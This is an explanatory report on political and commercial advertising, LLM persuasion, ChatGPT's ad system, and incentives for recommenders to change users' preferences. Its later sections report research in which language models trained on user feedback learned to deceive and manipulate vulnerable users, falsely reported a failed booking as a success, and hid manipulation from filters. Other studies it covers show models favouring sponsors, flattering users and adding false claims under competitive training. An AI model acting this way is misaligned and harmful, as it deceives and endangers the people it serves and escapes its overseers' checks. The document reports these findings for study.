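Aggarwal and colleagues knew who voted but not for whom, so they could not measure whether the ads changed people's choice of candidate, which was the ads' main purpose. They also had to leave out voters over 55 because records were lost. Other research suggests that ads can affect an election through turnout. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites an estimate by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti that seeing 21 more television ads from the Democratic side than from the Republican side raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points.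 The increase came largely from more Democratic supporters and fewer Republican supporters voting.

### What happened when Meta removed political ads

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with other ads. On Facebook, the average person in the control group saw political ads 132 times.

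Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation or donations. One reason may be that few of the ads were meant to change minds. Fundraising ads made up 46% of presidential ad impressions on Facebook, and persuasion ads made up 26%. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's ads, while undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

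For another group of Facebook users, the researchers removed only the political ads that campaigns had targeted using customer lists, records of visits to the campaigns' websites or lookalike audiences. These ads made up 62% of political ad impressions. People in this group were slightly more likely to report voting for Trump, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Removing all political ads produced no such change, so chance is the more likely explanation.

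The experiment could not rule out effects large enough to justify the cost of the ads. Allcott and colleagues estimated that $1,000 of presidential ads gained 14 net votes, with a confidence interval from a loss of one to a gain of 30. A net vote is a one-vote change in the gap between the candidates, so a person who switches sides counts as two. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for television works out to about six votes per $1,000. The ads could also have raised up to $2,208 in donations for every $1,000 spent.

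Several of the researchers worked for Meta, although the company could not block publication. The volunteers may not have been typical voters. The study also took place in the last six weeks of a hard-fought presidential race, which Kalla and Broockman's results suggest is one of the least promising settings for persuasion.

### Whether matching the ad to the voter helps

The best-known test of tailored political ads is *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023). MIT News describes the method in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Of the more than 23,000 people in the first stage, some watched one of many video ads about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, while a control group read only basic information. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which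 ad would work best on which people.

In the next stage, more than 5,000 new participants each saw an ad chosen by the model, the ad that had done best overall, or one picked at random. Choosing the ad by a single characteristic, such as party, was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best overall ad. Using more characteristics, up to four, brought no further gain.

A shortage of data may be part of the reason. If each of four characteristics has three possible values, there are 81 types of person. With ten ads for each policy, 23,000 participants would provide only about 14 people for each combination of ad and type. A model can pool data from similar types, but real differences in taste would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

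The 70% advantage also depended on the campaign. It appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment, where the ads promoted different policies and the model had to choose which policy to raise with each person.

Matching ads to groups can help only if the best ad differs between groups. The size of the gain depends on what the researchers compare matching with. Suppose a campaign has two ads and an audience that is half young and half old. The table shows how many percentage points each choice would add to the campaign's support.

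| Who sees which ad | Gain among young people | Gain among old people | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees ad A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone sees ad B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Each person sees one at random | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Each group sees its better ad | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Each group sees its worse ad | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Matching ads to groups is 17% better than showing everyone ad A, 40% better than choosing ads at random, and 133% better than showing each group the wrong ad. For a campaign that would otherwise show everyone ad A, only the 17% gain is relevant.

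Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* compared targeted ads with randomly chosen ones. Six days before the 2020 election, 1,500 people each watched one of five real anti-Biden ads, chosen at random. A model trained on their responses then chose the ads for 900 more people. Targeting made no significant difference on average. But among 586 people who belonged to neither party and had not yet voted, it reduced the share who intended to vote for Biden by 7.1 points.

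That would be a very large effect, and there are reasons to doubt it. The subgroup was small, and the result was no longer significant under one standard statistical method. The study also assigned people to groups by when they took the survey instead of at random. However, less than an hour separated the two stages, and checks found no systematic difference between the groups. Because the comparison was with random ads, a campaign that already used its best ad would probably gain less.

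Choosing the right people can matter more than choosing the right ad. Working America, the organisation that ran Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments, used early trials to find groups of voters who responded, then sent its canvassers to similar people. This is the same idea as an uplift model. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state it produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. But the method found persuadable groups in only some elections, and the experiments tested doorstep conversations, not ads.

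Campaigns also find it harder than shops to improve their targeting, because the ballot is secret. David Rand, a researcher on the 2023 study, told MIT News that a company selling widgets soon knows who bought one.

### Messages written by language models

A language model can write a different message for each person, which tailors the message more closely than choosing between five finished ads. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested whether this is more persuasive in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They collected details such as age and politics from 8,587 people and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, use them to write messages on four political issues. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and generic messages by the same model moved it by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

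Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports two experiments with 3,681 people in total. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view on immigration or on the role of teachers' political opinions in the classroom. Its messages typically moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and messages tailored to the person moved it about as much as generic ones. Exchanging several messages with the model did not clearly increase persuasion either.

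In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky reached a different conclusion, that people found political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. They matched ads to how open people were to new experience, and used a language model to rewrite ads for more or less open readers.

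The results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Simchon and colleagues asked people to judge how persuasive an ad was, while the other two teams measured people's opinions on the issue itself. Someone can rate an ad highly because it suits her taste, or because she already agreed with it, without changing her mind.

The studies also made different comparisons. Simchon and colleagues tested whether an ad worked better on people it suited than on people it did not. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with generic ones, both written by GPT-4 to persuade. Matching looks much better when compared with a poor match than with a strong message for everyone, as in the example with two ads. Personality may also be a better basis for tailoring than age or party, but these experiments did not compare them directly.

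Tailoring may still have a small benefit. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more. If a generic message moved opinion by 3 points and a tailored one by 3.5, their experiments would probably have missed the difference, though it might still be useful to a campaign. All three teams also used models from around 2023, which were far weaker than those available in late 2026. Better models may write better tailored messages, but they may improve generic messages just as much.

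### Field tests outside the United States

Ads might have more influence in countries with many parties, where voters have more options close to their own views. *The effectiveness of tailored online campaigning*, by Klüver and Thieme, reports an experiment with the German Greens during the 2024 European Parliament election. Some postcode areas received ads about the priorities of middle-aged women, while others received generic Green ads. The campaign reached 686,000 women, but the tailored ads had no detectable effect on turnout or on the Greens' vote share. In a survey afterwards, very few women in the target group remembered the ads.

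The postcode results could have hidden a modest effect. If middle-aged women cast 15% of the votes in an area and the tailored ads raised Green support among them by one point, the party's share there would rise by only 0.15 points. The survey points to a more basic problem, that the ads could not persuade people who never noticed them.

Allcott and colleagues converted the results of several field experiments into net votes gained per 1,000 impressions. In one, Anselm Hager tested ads for the centre-right CDU in Berlin. In another, José Ramón Enríquez and colleagues used Facebook ads to tell voters in Mexico how their local government had performed. The experiments also include one in Florida, described in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022), in which people saw ads for Democrats more than 1.1 million times. The confidence intervals below are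 calculated from the standard errors that Allcott and colleagues report.

| Election | Net votes per 1,000 impressions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.7 |
| Florida, 2018 | −0.4 | −16 to 15 |
| Berlin, 2016 | 0.9 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
| Mexico, 2018 | 23 | −5 to 51 |

By this measure, the Florida experiment could have missed an effect many times larger than the estimate for 2020, though it is often grouped with experiments that found almost no effect. The Mexican estimate is by far the largest, but it is very uncertain. A large effect would be plausible there because the ads gave voters information they may not have had about a local government, while American presidential ads mostly repeat what voters have already heard.

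*The persuasiveness of political targeting* (Chu, 2025) tracked which political ads people saw before the 2021 Dutch general election and surveyed them about their votes. People who saw a party's ads repeatedly were more likely to vote for it, especially if they knew little about politics or online privacy. The effects were small, and part of the link may exist because parties show more ads to people who already seem likely to support them. Ads about issues that mattered to the voter did better, and those that also came from a party the voter liked made the best impression. According to the University of Amsterdam, Dutch parties mostly relied on broad categories instead of detailed profiles, so the study provides little evidence about what more precise targeting could do.

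### What a small effect could do in a close race

In 2020 Biden won Arizona by 0.3 percentage points, or 10,457 votes out of about 3.4 million. We can estimate whether ads could have closed that gap with a simple formula:

change in margin = 2 × *N* × *r* × *p* × *s* × (1 − *o*)

Here *N* is the number of voters, *r* is the share the campaign reaches, and *p* is the share of those people whom it persuades to switch sides. The share who are still persuaded when they vote is *s*, and the share of the gain that the opponent cancels out is *o*. The formula multiplies by two because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

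The table is for a campaign that reaches half the voters. It starts with Kalla and Broockman's best estimate, that one person in 800 is persuaded, and then changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Persuaded at first | Still persuaded | Cancelled by opponent | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 800 | 100% | 0% | 4,250 votes |
| Targeting makes the ads 70% more effective | 1 in 471 | 100% | 0% | 7,200 votes |
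| The same, but the opponent responds | 1 in 471 | 100% | 50% | 3,600 votes |
| Early ads whose effect mostly fades | 1 in 50 | 10% | 0% | 6,800 votes |
| Most optimistic estimate | 1 in 175 | 100% | 0% | 19,400 votes |

Only the most optimistic estimate is large enough to change the result in Arizona. The rows with targeting are generous, because they use the 70% figure from a survey about policies to estimate votes for a candidate. But the estimate of one in 800 comes mostly from experiments with a few leaflets, calls or visits, and a campaign that reaches people hundreds of times might do better.

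Ads could decide a closer election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of nearly six million. With the same reach and the best estimate of one in 800, a campaign could shift the margin there by about 7,500 votes. Even if the opponent cancelled out 90% of that, the remaining 750 votes would exceed Bush's margin.

Reach and persistence matter just as much when the initial effect looks large. Jacobs-Harukawa argues that a 7.1-point fall in Biden's support among unaligned voters, who made up 35.1% of registered voters in Arizona, would have cost him the state. This fall would reduce his statewide vote share by about 2.5 points if the campaign reached all of these voters and the effect lasted until they voted. If it reached half of them and a tenth of the effect lasted, his share would fall by about 0.12 points, and he would still have won.

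The assumption about how the opponent responds is the hardest to check. Experiments measure what happens when one campaign contacts a few more voters while everything else stays the same. In a real race, both sides advertise. If they are equally good at it, their gains cancel out, as they did for the two tent shops.

Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate of $170 per vote suggests that a campaign could have gained enough votes to cover Arizona's whole margin with about $1.8 million of television ads. That would be a small sum in a presidential race, but the calculation assumes that the last vote costs no more than the first and that the other side does not respond. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that testing ads to find the most persuasive ones mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show those ads to large numbers of voters.

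## Advertising and persuasion by language models

A language model can ask a person what she thinks and answer her objections, which might make it more persuasive than any ad that stays the same however the viewer reacts, such as a campaign video. OpenAI has sold ads in ChatGPT since early 2026, but so far it has used conversations with users mainly to choose which ads to show them, not to persuade them to buy.

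### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is taking two children camping in October, has $200 to spend and doesn't want another leaky tent. A search engine might have received only the words "family tent". According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, the ad system uses the context and intent of her current conversation. If she has personalisation switched on, it also uses some information from her other ChatGPT use. A tent shop provides the ad, a link to its website and "context hints", which describe the topics or conversations where its tents might be relevant. The hints help match the ad to conversations but do not guarantee that it will appear in a particular one.

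OpenAI described the design in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, which appeared on its *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the process:

1. The software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
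2. A fast, approximate search finds ads that might match.
3. A language model trained for the task interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
4. Separate checks assess each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget and OpenAI's policies, and remove duplicates.
5. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
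6. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

The language model in the third step is the main difference from Meta's system. It can interpret what someone wants over several turns of conversation (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*), so it could connect the budget the woman mentioned at the start with the leak she mentioned later.

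The auction is second-price, and relevance affects the ranking. An advertiser sets the most it will pay per click or per thousand impressions, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click. Suppose an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. A tent shop that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9 scores 2.7 and beats a travel insurer that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.5. The shop then pays $2.78 a click, just enough to match the insurer's score of 2.5. OpenAI says the system aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but does not explain in its guide how the system weighs one against the other.

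The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's answer. Adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan may see ads, while Plus, Pro and Business subscribers do not. OpenAI also tries to exclude anyone under 18, partly by predicting users' ages. In October it introduced a second format, which shows picture ads while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)).

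Chatbot advertising has quickly adopted the methods of older platforms. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now pay by the click or have the software optimise for an outcome such as a purchase. Advertisers can install a tracking pixel, send sales reports from their servers and target custom audiences. On 31 August, OpenAI said ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, an amount Meta's ads earn in about a day and a half. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the research firm eMarketer expects AI search's share of American search advertising revenue to grow from 0.7% to 13.6% in 2029.

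OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT ads work includes an online retailer whose sales from the ads were three times what it spent on them. That figure includes sales to any customers who would have bought anyway. Such customers may be more common on ChatGPT than on Facebook, because someone who asks ChatGPT to compare tents has probably already decided to buy one.

### Whether the ads affect the answers

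OpenAI says that it labels ads clearly, that advertisers cannot see people's conversations and that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes, the ad services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the answers. A different model writes a neutral introduction to each ad. If the ad system fails, the user still gets an answer.

This is a stronger safeguard than a promise, because the tent shop has no way to buy a mention in the answer. But OpenAI still has a commercial reason to steer people towards shopping, since a conversation about tents can earn money from ads and one about a poem usually can't. Separate code would not stop a company from training its chatbot to do this, though there is no sign that OpenAI does. Outsiders could look for such steering by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads, but they would need to repeat the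 questions many times because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported that the ads had not affected the company's measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. OpenAI sells the ads and produced these figures itself, and trust would not fall if people failed to notice a subtle bias.

Ads can also reach groups unequally, as they did on Facebook, even if a language model's answers are unbiased. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) have begun to study this in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans.

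Google can place ads above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. These ads go through Google's existing auctions, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

OpenAI is also testing ads that can hold a conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced "Sponsored Agents", which let a person who clicks an ad chat with an AI agent sponsored by a business. Someone shopping for a tent would know that she had left the ordinary answer, but the tent shop's agent could respond to her worries about leaks, which a picture of a tent can't do. Separating ads from answers does not limit how persuasive such an agent may be.

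### Models told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu and colleagues tested how 23 leading models responded to instructions that gently steered them towards sponsored products. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, as *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts.

*Just Ask for a Table* re-tested the finding and identified a simple defence. Adding a request for a table, about thirty tokens long (roughly two dozen words), defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table probably helps because it puts the two prices side by side. But a traveller has to suspect a problem before she thinks to ask for a table, and she can't compare flights that the model leaves out.

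In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma trace the bias to the role a model is given. This makes sense, since a model that works for an airline has a different job from one that works for the traveller. But the traveller may not know which one she is talking to.

In the flight experiment, the model that wrote the answer had instructions to favour the sponsor. The experiments show that many models would comply if a company wanted to sell recommendations this way, and any business that builds a shopping assistant on such a model can add the instruction in a sentence. They do not show that ChatGPT's recommendations are for sale, because OpenAI says that the model that answers ChatGPT users has no such instructions and that other software adds the ad afterwards.

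Users might not notice ads in a chatbot's answers. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that included personalised product ads in its answers, and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. If that result holds more widely, a platform that measured only user satisfaction would have little reason to keep ads out of its answers.

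### How persuasive a conversation can be

The best evidence on persuasion by conversation comes from politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (Science, December 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers used a scale from 0 to 100 to compare people's opinions after a conversation to those of control groups.

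Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message of about 200 words written by the same model. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from exchanging several messages, but their experiments were much smaller. About 40% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

The study then compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Training it for persuasion raised its effect by up to 51%. In the most successful method, the model wrote several possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade the person most. This method made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

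Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average. This fits the earlier experiments with written messages, which found no benefit from tailoring but could have missed one this small. The gain might be worth having for a campaign that already has the data, but improving the argument it gives everyone would help far more.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to concentrate on information, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56%. The researchers found no evidence that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of reliable ones. Whatever the cause, a system that selected replies for persuasion alone would not correct the loss of accuracy, because its objective does not penalise false claims.

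In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in the same month, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The figures below are for people who initially opposed the model's candidate.

| Election | Participants | Average movement towards the model's candidate, on a 100-point scale |
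|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, 1.5 towards Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The pro-Harris result was roughly four times the effect of video ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims.

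Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on this scale still prefers the other candidate, so a move of 10 points does not mean that 10% of people changed their vote. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot as part of a study, while a campaign would have to persuade its opponents' supporters to start the conversation. In the formula for Arizona, conversation increases the share of people persuaded but probably reduces the share reached. ChatGPT's ads do not easily solve this problem, because OpenAI said when it announced them in January 2026 that they would not appear near conversations about politics.

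### Moloch's Bargain

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to make models persuasive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for beating a competitor. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which describes how competition can push everyone to sacrifice something they value.

In the experiment, language models had three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and instructed them to remain truthful.

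The audience consisted of 20 fictional people, each with a biography, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For every item, each of them read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one. El and Zou used these reactions in two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. The losing message is discarded.
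- **Text feedback.** The model learns from the winning message and also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two options. The idea is that a comment such as "I like that it mentions the colours" contains more information than a vote.

Text feedback minimises the following loss:

loss = −ln *P*(winning message) − λ Σ ln *P*(thoughts of audience member *i*)

*P* is the probability that the model gives to the text, and the sum covers all 20 members of the audience. El and Zou set λ, the weight on the thoughts, to 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither version contains a term for accuracy.

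The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new items. Equally good models would each win half the time. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims about products ("misrepresentation") and fabricated information ("disinformation"). The table shows the results for text feedback, which produced slightly larger gains on average.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False messages before training | False messages after training |
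|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as "silicone", although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. El and Zou also measured two other harms. The share of campaign statements containing populist language, such as an attack on "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The share of social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose slightly for both models but remained below 2%.

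Across the two models and five measures, harm increased in nine of ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular.

The paper's headline figures make the effects look larger than they were. Its abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 (1.7%) before training to 49 (4.8%) afterwards. That is a clear change, but from a low base. The sales result is much weaker. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 and Llama's from about 23 to 27, differences that could easily be due to chance. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback.

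The main limitation is that the audience was simulated. Its members saw only the two messages, so they could not discover that the watch case might not be silicone. Real customers can read reviews, return a product or warn other people, and El and Zou acknowledge that such reactions might reduce the deception. But buyers discover many false claims only after the sale, as with the leaking tent.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by details such as age, education and income. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The audience therefore affects which harmful behaviours a model learns.

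They also tested one result on real people, who compared product descriptions the Llama model wrote before and after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the model's success rate with simulated customers. This is good evidence that training a model on a simulated audience can make it more persuasive to people. However, the participants were stating a preference, not spending their own money.

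If two rival shops both trained their models this way, neither would gain an advantage, as with the two tent shops that both advertise. Their customers, however, would read more false claims. Meta's AdLlama learned similarly from real clicks, but Jiang and colleagues did not report whether its ads became less truthful.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's checks rejected the job. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

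### Learning which users to deceive

In *Moloch's Bargain*, the majority of the audience chose the winning message, so a lie that worked on only one person in 20 would not help a model win. A chatbot that receives a separate rating from each user can learn to treat users differently.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small language models on ratings from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot. The models gave emotional support and advice, answered political questions and helped users make bookings.

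The models learned to deceive and manipulate users when doing so earned better ratings. A booking assistant claimed a reservation had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error. A model acting as a therapist told a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his working week. The ratings came at the end of the conversation, before the simulated users could suffer the consequences.

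The researchers then made most users resistant to manipulation, so that attempting it would usually earn a model a bad rating. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise those users from what they said and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with vulnerable users, and might find none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often missed the problem.

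The training rewarded the models for high ratings, and treating vulnerable people differently from everyone else earned the highest ratings overall. Nobody had told the models to look for vulnerable people. For a similar reason, Meta's ad software may show more scams to people who click on them, but a language model can also invent the false claims used to deceive them.

To reduce manipulation, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training and used another language model to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter did not catch.

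The result is uncertain because the users were simulated, as in *Moloch's Bargain*. The researchers decided how the vulnerable users would respond, and real people might reward bad advice less often or reveal their weaknesses less clearly. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour when the rewards favour it, but not how often real users' ratings favour it.

A commercial chatbot has since had a milder version of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said one of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training that limited flattery. The flattery affected users in general, and OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

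## Whether a system paid for clicks learns to change people

An ad system can get more clicks by finding people who already respond to an ad. It could also change people so that they respond more often. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that social media algorithms were already doing this. He argued that software built to maximise clicks does better if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it serves their existing preferences. His example was people with extreme political views, whose clicks tend to be easier to predict, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

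Russell was writing about recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and articles people see. Most later research has also studied these systems rather than ads, but the argument applies to ad systems too because they also choose what to show by predicting responses.

The software gets more clicks from predictable people because it has to guess what each person will click. Suppose Cara clicks on 10% of the posts she sees about each of five topics, while Dan clicks on 30% of posts about one topic and 2% of posts about the other four. Dan's average across the five topics is lower, at 7.6%. But once the software has found his favourite topic, it can show him only that topic and get three times as many clicks from him as from Cara. If it could narrow Cara's interests until they resembled Dan's, it would get more clicks from her too.

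### The next click and the clicks after it

Whether a system has any reason to do this depends on which clicks its objective counts. Suppose a user clicks on item A 10% of the time and on item B 8% of the time, but seeing B once raises her chance of clicking on it in future to 20%. A system that maximises the next click shows her A. A system that maximises clicks over ten showings compares these totals:

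| Item shown ten times | Clicks from the first showing | Clicks from the other nine | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 9 × 0.10 = 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.08 | 9 × 0.20 = 1.80 | 1.88 |

Only the long-term system chooses B. It gives up 0.02 of a click at first and gains 0.10 of a click every time after that.

The result depends on how much people change. Over *n* showings, B gets more clicks than A if

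(*n* − 1)(*b*′ − *a*) > *a* − *b*

where *a* is the click rate for A, *b* is the rate for B at first and *b*′ is the rate for B after she has seen it once. If seeing B raised her click rate only to 10.1%, B would need 22 showings to get ahead. If it raised the rate to 9%, B would never catch up, and the system would do best by serving the preferences she already had.

Reinforcement learning can optimise for a long-term total like this one. It usually multiplies each later reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. When γ is 0, only the next click counts. Over an unlimited series of showings, B has the higher discounted total in this example if γ is above about 0.17, so even a system that heavily discounted the future would choose it.

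Russell described algorithms that maximise the probability that a user clicks on the items she sees. Taken literally, that is the short-sighted objective, which gives a system no reason to choose B. The estimated action rate in Meta's ad auction is short-sighted too, because it predicts the response to a single impression. Russell's conclusion therefore follows only if something in the design or training of these systems rewards them for later clicks.

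A short-sighted system can still change people by accident. If it shows B once while exploring, the user's chance of clicking on B rises to 20%, and B becomes the best choice for the next click as well. From then on, it shows her B every time, as the long-term system does.

### How selection can bring the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. Such a shift can be harmless or even desirable, as when a collision alarm prompts a driver to brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. A news recommender could cause a less welcome shift by driving away moderate readers, which would leave a more predictable audience, or by changing its readers' interests.

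A system made short-sighted still has an incentive to change people, but it behaves as if it did not. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden". They found that selecting among short-sighted models can reveal it. They used population-based training, which trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%.

Suppose a company trains 20 models to maximise the next click, and one of them shows B because of a random error. Over ten showings, that model gets 1.88 clicks while the others get 1.0. If the company keeps and copies the model with the most clicks, its future models will show B, although it never trained any model to look beyond the next click.

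Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a model plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. It stands in for changing users, which also brings a small loss now and a larger gain later. A model that maximises only its current score should not cooperate, and models with ordinary training almost never did. Models from population-based training often cooperated, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

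Cooperation could also arise without selection. The researchers tried Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, with γ set to 0. In three of five runs, the model cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its choices, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. The algorithm then credited the new choice with points the earlier one had earned.

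The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. As a remedy, they tried "context swapping", which moves each model to a different group of users before it can benefit from changes it has caused. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

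Companies also select among models when they run A/B tests. If the same people stay in each group for weeks, a model that changes them so that they click more will get a higher score. Krueger and colleagues did not test a commercial system, so we don't know whether people change enough during such tests to affect which model the company chooses.

### What happened to simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-term recommenders on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Most users started in one area, but users in some other areas chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there.

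The researchers measured engagement in the usual way, then recalculated it using the user's initial preferences, and again using the "natural" preferences she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations. In a further test, they added both measures to the recommender's objective, with the same weight as ordinary engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
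|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

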